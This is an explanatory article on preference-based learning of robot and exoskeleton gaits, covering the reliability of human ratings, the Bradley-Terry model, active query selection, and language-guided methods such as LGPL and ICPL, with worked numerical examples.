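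The repeatability coefficient was 39 millimetres, meaning that about 95 per cent of repeated ratings should fall within that distance of each other. The median participant's ratings covered only 40 millimetres in total, so two ratings of the same setting could differ by nearly as much as the ratings of the best and worst settings. When the same kind of scale is used to rate pain, the coefficient is 12 to 20 millimetres.

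El Husaini and colleagues checked rankings as well as ratings, because a person can be unsure where to put a mark and still know which walk was more comfortable. They looked at whether each setting came out as more, less or equally comfortable compared with the one before it. The two rounds agreed 48 per cent of the time on comfort and 46 per cent of the time on a second question, about how helpful the exoskeleton was as the foot left the ground. Random answers would agree about a third of the time.

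This result is hard to reconcile with the consistent choices of the people who turned a dial. One difference is that comfort is only part of why people prefer a setting. Another is that three minutes is long enough to get used to a setting, and some participants said they had stopped noticing a change by the end. They also could not explore the settings freely beforehand, so some may have been forming a standard of comfort while they were rating. For 6 of the 14 participants, the most comfortable region moved towards more moderate settings in the second round.

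### Feeling a walk and watching one

People who wear a device feel every step, whereas the owner of a robot dog only watches the robot walk. Shepherd and Rouse's experiment allows a direct comparison of feeling and watching. Seven people with below-knee amputations walked up and down a room on the adjustable foot while several prosthetists watched from the side. The researchers tested 13 levels of stiffness three times each, in random order. After every walk, the wearer and the prosthetists separately indicated whether they would make the foot stiffer or softer.

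When a prosthetic foot was 5.6 per cent stiffer than a typical wearer preferred, the wearer would ask for a softer one 84 per cent of the time. The prosthetists were that consistent only when the foot was 23 per cent stiffer than they themselves preferred. They also preferred a stiffness 26 per cent higher than the wearers did. They described a wide range of settings as looking good, and one acknowledged later in the experiment that the changes were too small to see.

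If professionals who assess how people walk are this inconsistent, an untrained owner watching a robot dog may be no better. The comparison with the wearers exaggerates the gap somewhat, because they had more practice and did extra trials close to their preferred stiffness. Some wearers also changed how they used their knees, which hid the foot's effect from observers.

A prosthetist who can't see the difference between two stiffnesses may be missing something that matters to the patient, but an owner who only wants a robot dog to look nervous loses nothing if two walks look the same. People probably have a less precise target when they watch a device than when they wear one, but the robot dog's owner may not need a precise target. None of these experiments had people choose a robot dog's gait twice, so it isn't known how consistent their choices would be.

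### Preferences that depend on the question

A more basic objection is that asking people what they prefer partly creates the preference. The psychologist Paul Slovic made this case in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In a well-known example, one bet offers a good chance of a small prize and another offers a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet when picking between them, yet put a higher price on the long shot when asked what each is worth. No single ranking of the bets fits both answers. An owner might likewise pick the calmer of two robot walks when seeing them together but give the livelier one a higher score out of ten.

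*Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (Welker, Voloshina and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that seems to support Slovic. A man with a below-knee amputation wore a powered artificial foot and repeatedly judged whether the current setting was better or worse than the one before. He spent 23 seconds on each setting, and a program used his answers to choose new ones. At the end he tried three settings in any order he liked. He preferred the program's starting setting, which he called "just right", and ranked a generic setting second and the optimised setting last.

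The program's whole search had apparently led away from what he wanted. His preference may have changed during the search, or 23 seconds may have been too short to judge a setting he would have to live with. The search method could also have failed while his preference stayed the same. A case with one participant can't show which explanation is right, so it is better evidence that an optimised setting should be checked before it is trusted than that he had no preference to find.

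Shepherd and Rouse's wearers chose consistently, which counts against the strongest version of Slovic's objection. The stiffnesses came in random order, so the starting point could not have led them to a particular answer. The researchers based the range on a preference each wearer expressed after practising, and people who simply favoured the middle of a range would also look consistent. But the prosthetists watched the same range and settled on a higher stiffness.

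A preference can also be both constructed and stable. Shepherd and Rouse's wearers first practised for about half an hour while the researchers pointed out when the foot became stiffer or softer. The wearers may have formed their preferences then and kept them for the rest of the session. El Husaini and colleagues' participants had no such practice. If this explains the difference, an owner should spend some time watching varied walks before the program relies on their choices, and should be able to choose again after living with the result. Nobody in these experiments repeated their choice weeks later, when preferences may have shifted.

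Conversation can also influence people's choices. In a later part of Shepherd and Rouse's experiment, each wearer worked with a prosthetist to agree on a stiffness. One wearer who had been very consistent when choosing alone moved much closer to the prosthetist's preference, and later explained that they trusted the prosthetist's judgement.

Welker and colleagues also adjusted the powered foot for two wearers based on what each said while walking. The wearers later tried the resulting setting alongside others without knowing which was which. One found his setting comfortable at first but said that it "didn't feel good later". The other complained that his had "definitely not enough push-off" and said that a setting chosen by a program to save energy had the perfect amount. Both used more energy with the setting they had reached by talking than with any of the others. The wearers did not also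 tune the same foot silently with a dial, so talking may not be the cause.

Having to give reasons can change a person's choice. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts' ratings than students who only rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are easy to put into words, which may not be why they liked or disliked something.

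Disagreeing with experts about jam is arguably not a mistake. Wilson and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem in a later experiment by letting students choose a poster to take home and measuring how satisfied they were with it. Those who had given reasons before choosing were less satisfied a few weeks later. Neither experiment involved movement, and someone trained to describe gaits might give better reasons than a student describing jam. For an untrained owner, it seems safer to choose between two walks first and explain the choice afterwards, if at all. If asked for a reason first, the owner might mention speed because it is easy to name, and then pick the faster dog even though the slower one looked more nervous.

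## Learning an objective from comparisons

When an owner watches two walks and picks the more nervous one, a program can use that choice to estimate the intended parameters ω*, because some values of ω make the choice more likely than others. The owner does not specify any speeds or angles. In each cycle of preference learning, the robot performs two trajectories, the owner picks one, and the program updates its estimate of ω* and uses it to choose the next two trajectories.

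### From choices to an estimate

The program needs a formula that connects scores to choices. People make mistakes, especially between similar options, so the formula gives a probability. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r_ω(A)) / [exp(r_ω(A)) + exp(r_ω(B))]

Here r_ω(A) is the total reward of trajectory A when the reward parameters are ω. Each trajectory's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. The chance is 50 per cent if the rewards are equal, 73 per cent for a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1, and 95 per cent for one whose reward is higher by 3.

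Suppose that speed is the only unknown, that the owner's target is 0.43 metres per second, and that a walk at speed v scores −100(v − 0.43)². A walk at 0.3 scores −1.69 and a walk at 0.5 scores −0.49. The scores differ by 1.2, so the owner picks the better walk about 77 per cent of the time:

exp(1.2) / [exp(1.2) + 1] ≈ 0.77

The multiplier of 100 is arbitrary and represents how consistently the owner chooses. With a multiplier of 10, the owner would pick the better walk only 53 per cent of the time.

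The program does not know the target, so it tries different values and keeps the one that best explains the recorded choices. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy, which Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, set out before adapting it for drones:

L(ω) = −Σ [y log P_ω(A over B) + (1 − y) log(1 − P_ω(A over B))]

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and y is 1 if the owner picked A and 0 if the owner picked B. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the owner's choices.

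Say the owner preferred 0.5 to 0.3, and then 0.4 to 0.6. Four possible targets fit these answers as follows:

| Possible target (m/s) | Loss from choosing 0.5 over 0.3 | Loss from choosing 0.4 over 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 2.13 |
| 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 4.02 | 4.02 |

The total is lowest at 0.45, close to the true target. With only the first answer, the best fit would have been the robot's top speed, because raising the target always makes a preference for 0.5 over 0.3 more certain. Many programs therefore start from a prior and use Bayes' rule to update a probability for every possible ω, instead of choosing a single best fit.

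The model handles a ranking in much the same way, as a series of choices in which the owner picks the best of all the walks, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

Because the model uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A program can therefore learn that the owner prefers one walk to another without learning whether the owner likes either.

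### How much one answer can tell

An owner who never makes a mistake picks whichever speed is closer to the target. The answer reveals only on which side of the midpoint the target lies. If the program places each midpoint in the middle of the remaining range, every answer halves that range, and five answers narrow 1 metre per second to about 0.03. For a target of 0.43, the search could go like this, with the last column taken from the Bradley–Terry model:

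| Speeds shown (m/s) | Midpoint | Closer speed | Range that remains | Chance that the owner picks the closer speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 and 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 to 0.500 | 94% |
| 0.150 and 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.250 to 0.500 | over 99% |
| 0.275 and 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.375 to 0.500 | 90% |
| 0.338 and 0.538 | 0.438 | 0.338 | 0.375 to 0.438 | 57% |
| 0.306 and 0.506 | 0.406 | 0.506 | 0.406 to 0.438 | 72% |

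A real owner would get all five right only about 35 per cent of the time. The later questions are harder because their midpoints lie close to the target, which makes the two walks almost equally good. A search that discards half the range after each answer can't recover from a mistake, but a program that keeps probabilities can, because later answers may outweigh the wrong one.

A comparison between two options yields at most one bit, however carefully the program chooses the pair. Picking one of the robot dog's 600 settings takes 9.2 bits, so the owner would have to make at least ten comparisons without error. If each answer were only 77 per cent reliable, it would carry at most 0.22 bits, and the owner would need at least 42 comparisons.

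Learning more parameters takes more answers, but the number of answers need not grow nearly as fast as the number of settings. Adding a parameter with ten possible values multiplies the number of settings by ten but adds only 3.3 bits to learn, which takes at least three or four perfect answers. The computation can grow as fast as the number of settings if the program keeps a separate estimate for each one.

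Ranking more than two walks at a time can provide more information, up to 2.6 bits for three walks and 4.6 for four, but the owner has to remember them all. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) report that exoskeleton users have difficulty remembering more than two trials at once, so the researchers asked each person to compare the current walk with the previous one.

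### Choosing the next pair

A program that selects its own questions is doing active query selection. The best questions are ones whose answers the program cannot predict but the owner can give easily. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a software toolbox for learning preferences about robots, use a measure called information gain that combines the two requirements:

gain = H(answer) − E_ω[H(answer | ω)]

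H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if ω were known, averaged over the values of ω that are still possible. That remaining uncertainty comes from the owner's inconsistency.

The following pairs show why both terms matter. Before any feedback, every target from 0 to 1 metre per second is equally likely, and the owner's actual target is again 0.43 metres per second.

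| Speeds shown (m/s) | How often the program could predict the answer | How often the owner picks the closer speed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 85% | over 99% | 0.40 bits |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 50% | 57% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 50% | 94% | 0.88 bits |

The owner can easily choose between the walks at 0.10 and 0.20, but the program could mostly have predicted the answer. It can't predict the choice between 0.49 and 0.51, but either answer would provide little information because the walks are nearly identical.

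A calculation of information gain is only as accurate as the scoring formula it uses. In this example, the calculated gain is even higher, at 0.98 bits, for a pair in which one robot stands still and the other moves at 1 metre per second. According to the model, an owner with a target of 0.43 would almost always choose the one standing still, because 0 is slightly closer to 0.43 than 1 is. A real owner would probably say that neither looks nervous and answer more or less at random. A program should therefore avoid extreme pairs, even when their calculated gain is high.

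Informative questions can also make the robot seem to learn nothing. In the five-question search, the last pair was 0.306 and 0.506. The program had nearly found the target, but the owner still saw one walk that was too slow and one that was too fast. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving through Interaction* that this happens more generally. A program that seeks information shows options that have equal scores under its current estimate. In their setting, where the score is a weighted sum of features, the true scores of these options get closer to zero as the estimate improves.

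Dennler and colleagues compare this approach with an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. The user ranks the candidates, and the algorithm moves and reshapes the distribution towards those ranked highest. The candidates improve, but many are so similar that people struggle to rank them.

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) first described their own method, CMA-ES-IG, in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*. It draws many candidates from the same distribution, groups them by similarity, and shows the user only the centre of each group. This makes the options easier to tell apart, and they still improve from one round to the next.

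Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users, who each ranked four options 30 times. They measured how closely the estimated preferences matched the true ones in direction, where 1 is a perfect match, and averaged this over the whole session.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
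| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

All three methods became less accurate as the number of features grew. CMA-ES-IG was the most accurate with 16 or 32 features, but plain information gain did better with 4 or 8. CMA-ES-IG showed better options on average at every feature count.

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects such as a cup, and a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness or anger through gestures. They ranked three movements at a time. When participants rated the methods from 0 (liked least) to 2 (liked best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63. Participants also found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES, though not significantly easier than information gain.

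These ratings measure the experience of teaching the robot. Dennler and colleagues could not directly check which method had best learned what the participants wanted. The robot dog has five parameters, close to the parameter counts at which information gain was more accurate in simulation, so its owner might have to trade some accuracy for a more satisfying session. That could still be worthwhile if the owner would otherwise see no progress and give up.

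### Learning from people who wear the robot

Several groups have tested preference learning on exoskeletons. Tucker and colleagues' 2019 algorithm, CoSpar, adjusts the gait of Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. Because walking in it takes no effort, measurements of energy use were a poor indicator of which gaits people liked.

CoSpar is designed mostly to give people good gaits rather than to ask the most informative question. It keeps a range of scoring functions that fit the wearer's answers so far, draws one at random, and has the exoskeleton walk with the gait that this function scores highest. Early draws differ widely, so the wearer tries a variety of gaits. As the answers accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the wearer spends more time walking with gaits close to a favourite.

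Three people without disabilities used CoSpar to find their preferred step length among 15 values from 8 to 18 centimetres. After each of 20 trials they compared the walk with the previous one, and they could also ask for a longer or shorter step. Each person then tried three step lengths that CoSpar had scored high, middling and low, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the order CoSpar predicted. Random rankings would all match about once in 216 attempts. But the three step lengths were chosen to have different scores, so the test did not show how precisely CoSpar had found each person's favourite.

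CoSpar does not scale well because it keeps an estimate for every combination of parameter values. Six gait parameters with ten values each would give a million combinations. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced LineCoSpar. In each round, it draws a line in a random direction through the best combination found so far, and considers only points on that line and combinations that already have feedback. LineCoSpar models choices with the Bradley–Terry model, plus a parameter for how noisy the answers are. This model replaced CoSpar's, which treats large mistakes as rarer, because it worked better in practice.

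Six people used LineCoSpar to adjust step length, duration, width and height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. After 30 trials, each person compared LineCoSpar's best gait with four random ones, without being told that the test had begun.

| Number of people | Comparisons in which the person preferred the program's gait |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| 1 | 3 out of 4 |
| 1 | 1 out of 4 |

The program's gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons with random gaits. This is a good result for a search through six parameters with at most 29 comparisons per person, although a random gait is fairly easy to beat. Only the extra trials revealed that the program had failed for the person who preferred three of the four random gaits.

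In both experiments, the wearers could suggest a change, such as a longer step, as well as compare gaits. These suggestions made the search faster in simulations, but they require people to predict how an untried gait will feel. Tucker and colleagues recommend that programs trust suggestions less than comparisons, because a user may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. Users must also know which setting to change, and someone who says only "more nervous" does not.

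In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri relied on comparisons alone. Their exoskeleton, eWalk, pushes the thighs backwards and forwards during each stride. Six numbers describe how strong each push is, when it peaks and how long it takes to build up. The program generated 40 random patterns of assistance and presented them in pairs. Eight healthy people walked for 20 seconds with one pattern, 5 seconds with no assistance and 20 seconds with another, then said which they preferred. Each person did this 12 times, which took about nine minutes of walking.

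Twelve comparisons can provide up to 12 bits of information, and choosing one of 40 patterns takes only 5.3. Twelve comparisons were therefore enough, partly because Ramella and colleagues had limited the options to patterns that a person could tell apart. A better pattern may have existed outside those 40.

In a validation round, each person compared their final pattern with versions in which Ramella and colleagues had changed the strength of a push by 2 newton-metres or its timing by 7 per cent of a stride. Most people chose the original consistently, but the validation failed for four of the eight when the build-up time changed. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people care less about build-up time if the strength and timing of the peak suit them. Alternatively, 12 comparisons may have been too few for the program to learn the best build-up time. The validation cannot distinguish between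 these explanations, because in both cases people would have no clear reason to choose the original.

Comparisons are not always faster than letting people adjust the device themselves. In a study by Schäfer and colleagues, participants needed about 11 minutes to set four timings with a thumbstick. Direct control works well when people can feel what each setting does and there are few enough settings to try one by one. Comparisons require less of the user, who never has to decide which setting to change.

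Researchers have also used preference learning on a four-legged robot. Tucker and colleagues mention an experiment with a Unitree A1 in which an operator's choices helped set how cautiously the robot's safety controller behaved. The aim was good performance within safe limits rather than an expressive walk.

### Fitting the choices for the wrong reason

A reward function can predict every recorded choice and still misrepresent what the user wants. Suppose the owner of the robot dog compared pairs of walks and always chose the one in which the dog's nose was lower, because of the lowered nose. If the dog also moved faster in each chosen walk, a reward that favours speed would predict the choices equally well. A program that learned this reward would make the dog run across the room with its body level.

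If speed and pitch are both in ω, the program can find the mistake by showing a slow walk with the nose down and a fast, level one. Active selection tends to find such pairs because the two explanations predict opposite answers. It cannot separate the explanations when the real reason is missing from ω. If a pacing gait always comes with quicker steps, an owner who likes quick steps would keep choosing it, and a program without a parameter for step frequency would infer that the owner likes the legs on each side to move together.

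The hip exoskeleton may have had a similar problem. Ramella and colleagues found that people tended to choose patterns in which the motors pushed with the movement of the leg and rarely against it. If people chose patterns for that reason, the preferred timing depends on how the person walks. But the learned reward depends only on the pattern's six numbers, and everyone walked at 1.1 metres per second, so it might recommend the wrong timing at another speed.

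Their reward was also a weighted sum of the six numbers, which cannot represent a preference for a value in the middle of a range. If someone prefers a push that peaks 15 per cent of the way through the stride to one that peaks at either 10 or 20 per cent, no weight on peak time fits both preferences, because a positive weight always favours later peaks and a negative weight always favours earlier ones. Ramella and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. The robot dog's reward avoids the problem by penalising the distance from a target, so a moderate speed can score higher than both a slow and a fast one.

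After the LineCoSpar experiment, Tucker and colleagues looked for formulas to explain the wearers' choices. A formula that favours walking with momentum matched all the choices of two people but only 12.5 per cent of another's. The opposite formula, which favours keeping the body balanced over the feet, matched all of that person's choices. They conclude that no single measure is likely to capture what everyone wants. A program that started with a reward fitted to other people would need enough comparisons from each new user to override it.

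None of these experiments directly tested whether a reward had fitted the choices for the wrong reason. Validation under the original conditions can show that a person likes a setting, but not why. A direct test would change the conditions after training, for example by asking the robot dog to walk nervously at a new speed, and have the owner judge the result.

### When the program needs a thousand answers

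The exoskeleton programs searched among gaits or patterns that already worked. The problem is much harder when the robot also has to learn the movement itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips from a person's choices between short clips.

Merk and colleagues applied the idea to a real drone. They wanted it to fly repeated vertical loops, which are easy to recognise but hard to score with a formula. They used a group of five neural networks to score each moment of flight, instead of a handful of reward parameters. Training alternated between collecting choices, fitting the networks to them, and improving the policy in a simulator. The program treated disagreement among the networks as uncertainty about the score, and used it to select pairs for comparison and to encourage the policy to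 try unfamiliar movements.

One person viewed 1,064 pairs of clips and could judge 1,000 of them. The labelling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone, which later learned to fly a vertical figure of eight by the same method.

The person who labelled the clips had also written a reward formula for the loops. Excluding ties, the formula agreed with that person's choices only 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Merk and colleagues take this as evidence that formulas miss qualities such as smoothness and timing. Some of the disagreement could also come from inconsistent answers to close comparisons. The program used each clip at most once, so nobody can check how consistently the person answered.

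The person's choices may also have left out things that matter. Merk and colleagues point out that someone watching a drone sees the shape of its path but not its energy use or exactly how fast it rotates, and the view depends on the camera angle. They report that their method achieved 88.4 per cent of the performance of a policy trained on the hand-written formula, compared with 55.2 per cent for a standard method. The formula supplied the choices in that test, so the results measure how well the method recovers a known objective, not how well it satisfies a person.

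A thousand comparisons were necessary partly because training a neural network means fitting far more than five numbers. The drone also had no formula to guide it, so it often failed to get past an initial half-flip, and choosing between two failed flips gives little information about what makes a loop look good.

The robot dog's owner would face a milder version of this problem. The dog can already walk, and only five numbers are unknown, so tens of comparisons might be enough. But if 15 of the 600 settings looked nervous to the owner, only about 5 per cent of random pairs would include at least one of them. In the other 95 per cent, the owner would have to judge which of two calm walks looked more nervous, and might not have a consistent answer. Starting with walks that fit the owner's description, even a vague one, would avoid many of these comparisons.

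## Using an instruction to choose what the person compares

Language-Guided Preference Learning (LGPL) has the user compare gaits that already fit their description. A language model turns an instruction such as "walk nervously" into several different gaits, the user ranks them, and a program estimates the intended gait parameters from the ranking. Clark and colleagues found that, with one ranking of four gaits, LGPL produced results that people usually preferred to gaits based on words alone or comparisons alone.

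### From an instruction to a new gait

An expert first writes a prompt with examples that pair a description of a gait with the value of ω that produces it. According to Clark and colleagues' project page, the prompt includes instructions to act as "a dog foot contact pattern expert" and always to answer with a velocity, a pitch and a foot contact pattern. All the experiments used GPT-4, which was prompted to reason in steps before answering.

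GPT-4 is prompted to write several varied candidates. For "happy", it proposes trots and bounds at different speeds and pitches. If it proposed four nearly identical trots, the user could not rank them reliably, even if all four looked happy.

The robot then performs each candidate, and the user ranks the walks from best to worst. A program uses gradient descent to search for the ω that makes this ranking most likely under the Bradley–Terry model, repeatedly adjusting the five numbers in ω in small steps. The robot's policy takes ω as an input, so the robot can use the result without retraining.

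In this example, which uses invented numbers, the owner of the robot dog asks for a nervous walk and would be happiest with a trot at 0.35 metres per second, with the nose tipped down by 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). The owner doesn't know these numbers, and the program doesn't have them. To keep the arithmetic short, all four of the language model's candidates are trots. Each loses points equal to 100 times the sum of its squared errors in speed and pitch.

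| Candidate | Speed (m/s) | Nose-down pitch (radians) | Score under the owner's target | Owner's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | −2.5 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −4.5 | 3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | −8.5 | 4 |

The program is given the candidates and the ranking but not the scores. The target that best explains the ranking is 0.36 metres per second and 0.15 radians, with a total loss of 0.27 over the six pairs, compared with 1.35 for candidate A's settings. If A were exactly what the owner wanted, C and D would be equally far from the target, and the owner would have had no reason to rank C above D. The program can therefore recommend a walk the owner has never seen, with settings between those of the candidates.

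The estimate came this close partly by luck, because the same ranking fits targets with speeds from about 0.23 to 0.4 metres per second and pitches from about 0.08 to 0.2 radians. An owner who wanted 0.25 metres per second and 0.19 radians would have ranked the four walks in the same order and received a walk 0.11 metres per second too fast.

The method does much worse if no candidate is close to what the owner wants. Suppose an owner wants a level walk at 0.9 metres per second. They would rank the candidates D, A, B, C. Every increase in the estimated speed would make that ranking more likely, so the program would set the speed as high as allowed. If the owner also wanted a pacing gait, the ranking would contain no evidence of it, because all four candidates trot.

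### Why one ranking can be enough

Better candidates make the owner's judgements more useful. In the earlier example, 15 of the robot dog's 600 settings looked nervous to the owner. Four random settings would include at least one of these only about 10 per cent of the time. If the language model chose the four instead, and each had an independent one-in-three chance of looking nervous, at least one would look nervous about 80 per cent of the time. One in three is a guess, but the model does not need to be very accurate to do far better than random selection.

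Four walks can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. A generous description of gait, speed and pitch carries 5.2 to 5.8 bits by the earlier estimate, so the two together could just about provide the 9.2 bits needed to pick one setting out of 600. A single verb carries only 0.6 to 2.8 bits, which would leave roughly 4 to 17 settings even after the best possible ranking.

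Real rankings provide less information than the maximum, because owners make mistakes and some orders may be impossible. For example, an owner who ranked the four trots by their distance from a target could produce only 18 of the 24 orders. But a ranking still provides information about the owner that no language model could get from the instruction alone.

LGPL splits the ranking of four into six pairs and treats them as separate choices. This overstates the evidence, because once the owner has put A ahead of B and B ahead of C, it follows that A is ahead of C. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a program learns more efficiently from a whole ranking than from one split into independent pairs.

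Clark and colleagues multiply the training data further by cutting each recording into short overlapping segments. They assume that if the user preferred one walk to another, the user would also prefer any segment of it to any segment of the other. With recordings of T time steps and segments of length k, n ranked walks give

(T − k)² × n(n − 1)/2

training pairs. Four five-second recordings at 50 steps a second, cut into one-second segments, would give 200² × 6 = 240,000 pairs. The owner has still made only one ranking, worth at most 4.6 bits. The segments may also mislead the program. If the owner preferred a walk because the dog hesitated once, halfway through, most of its segments would not contain the hesitation, but the program would count them all as better.

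There is also a limit on how many parameters four walks can determine. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, and four scores have only three independent differences. When the reward penalises the squared distance from a target, as LGPL's pitch term does, each difference depends on ω in a straight line:

(ρ − ρ_B)² − (ρ − ρ_A)² = 2ρ(ρ_A − ρ_B) + ρ_B² − ρ_A²

Here ρ is the target pitch, and ρ_A and ρ_B are the pitches of two walks. If the other terms behave the same way, a ranking of four walks can constrain at most three combinations of the five parameters. The starting point of the gradient descent and any limits on ω determine the rest. Segments do not solve this problem, because they differ only through the normal rhythm of the stride, which has nothing to do with the owner's taste.

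### Recovering an expert's settings

In a simulated test, Clark and colleagues had an expert choose the ω* that best expressed each of five emotions: happy, sad, scared, angry and excited. A program ranked 4, 8 or 12 trajectories by their total reward under ω*, so the rankings contained no human error. The researchers measured the mean squared error between each method's estimate and ω*, and ran each test with five random seeds.

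| Method | How it produces ω | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LGPL | Ranking of the language model's candidates | 0.223 |
| Comparisons alone | Ranking of random candidates | 0.455 |
| Language alone | One answer from the language model, as in Language to Rewards | 0.821 |

The paper reports that LGPL's error was 53 per cent lower than with comparisons alone and 62 per cent lower than with language alone. LGPL also has the lowest average error, but the averages give reductions of about 51 and 73 per cent. The figures may differ because Clark and colleagues calculated a percentage for each emotion and then averaged the percentages.

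LGPL's advantage was clearest with few ranked trajectories. With only four, comparisons alone often did worse than language alone, although comparisons alone had the better overall average. Language alone did well on some emotions, such as "happy", but was sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so a few very poor results could explain its worse average.

Mean squared error is only a rough measure of how different two walks look. If Clark and colleagues compared the raw values of ω, choosing a pace instead of a trot would make two indicators wrong by 1 each, adding 2 to the total squared error. A pitch error of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) would add only 0.04. Yet a viewer might easily notice that the robot's nose is too low and be unable to tell a pace from a trot, as Clark and colleagues assume.

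The test was also easy for the methods that use rankings, because the program fitted the same formula that had ranked the trajectories. A person's idea of sadness may not fit the formula at all. The comparisons-only method ranked random candidates, not ones chosen to be informative. Clark and colleagues argue that active selection does not help much with so few answers, but they left it out of the test, so it is unclear how much of LGPL's lead would remain against a program that picks its questions well.

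### What people thought of the walks

Clark and colleagues ran two studies with people. In the first, 11 people watched videos of gaits for the same five emotions, chose between them and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched the emotion. In the second, five people each described two behaviours of their own, ranked four candidates for each method that needed a ranking, and judged the final gaits. The whole study took about 20 minutes.

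| Method | Average rating, videos (11 people) | Average rating, live (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| LGPL | 5.46 | 5.5 |
| Comparisons alone | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| Language alone | 4.33 | 3.9 |
| Language alone, then verbal feedback | – | 4.2 |
| LGPL with the language model ranking its own candidates | 3.90 | – |

People preferred LGPL's gait 75.8 per cent of the time in the video study and 76.7 per cent in the live one. The live study is the better test of personalisation, because participants in the video study only judged finished gaits, and the rankings behind those gaits apparently came from the expert's settings, as in the simulation. The video results show that other people recognised the expert's idea of "sad", but they don't show that LGPL could adapt to those people's own ideas of it.

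However, the live study was very small. Two behaviours from each of five people, compared against three rival methods, give 30 comparisons, and 76.7 per cent matches 23 wins. Several comparisons came from the same person, so the 30 are not independent. The reported uncertainty is 10.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 in the video study.

Instead of ranking gaits, most people would first try verbal feedback. Participants watched the gait that GPT-4 had chosen from their description and then told GPT-4 what to change. One round of feedback improved the gait only 40 per cent of the time, according to Clark and colleagues' project page. Part of LGPL's advantage over verbal feedback may have come from showing people more gaits. Someone who ranks four gaits sees more of what the robot can do than someone who corrects one. A fairer test would let people watch four gaits before giving verbal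 feedback.

The average rating depended heavily on who ranked the candidates. In the last row of the table, GPT-4 proposed candidates as in LGPL but ranked them itself, and the average rating fell from 5.46 to 3.90. This was also lower than the rating for GPT-4's single direct answer, although that difference is small relative to the uncertainty. A better prompt might narrow the gap with LGPL, since Chen and colleagues found that language models give more useful rankings when they judge each criterion separately, but the model would still have to base its ranking on the instruction alone.

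LGPL also has limits that these studies did not test. It finds one fixed ω for the whole walk, but a nervous dog might creep forward, stop and back away. Clark and colleagues list such sequences as future work, and they expect the method to need more feedback as the number of parameters grows. Gradient descent needs a reward function that changes smoothly with ω. This hardly matters for 600 settings, because a program could score them all, but it would matter with many more parameters.

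An owner also has to rank a new set of walks for every new request, because an estimate of ω* for "nervous" gives no information about "playful". *Masked IRL* (2025) makes this criticism of personalised reward learning in general, which usually needs a new reward function for each preference and cannot apply what it learned to an unfamiliar instruction.

### Rewriting the reward after each round

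LGPL can only choose among behaviours that its five parameters can express. In-context preference learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), developed at about the same time, removes this restriction by having a language model write the whole reward function as code. The language model also interprets the person's choices, whereas LGPL uses the Bradley–Terry model for this.

The language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes six reward functions. A program trains a policy on each one and makes a video of the result. The person picks the best and the worst video. The program returns their two reward functions to the model, along with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. The model then writes six new reward functions. After five rounds, the person chooses the best of the five winners.

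Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and the final choice adds four, for a total of 49. By the same count, ranking four walks for LGPL takes up to five comparisons, so the "four queries" in Clark and colleagues' paper are four walks to rank, not four comparisons.

Yu and colleagues tested ICPL on nine simulated tasks, using known scoring formulas in place of the person. They compared it with three methods that learn a reward from comparisons alone. The table shows the results for the three walking and running tasks (higher is better). The columns for comparisons alone show the best of the three methods.

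| Task | Comparisons alone, 49 | Comparisons alone, 15,000 | 30 reward functions, no feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog following speed commands | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 | −0.007 |
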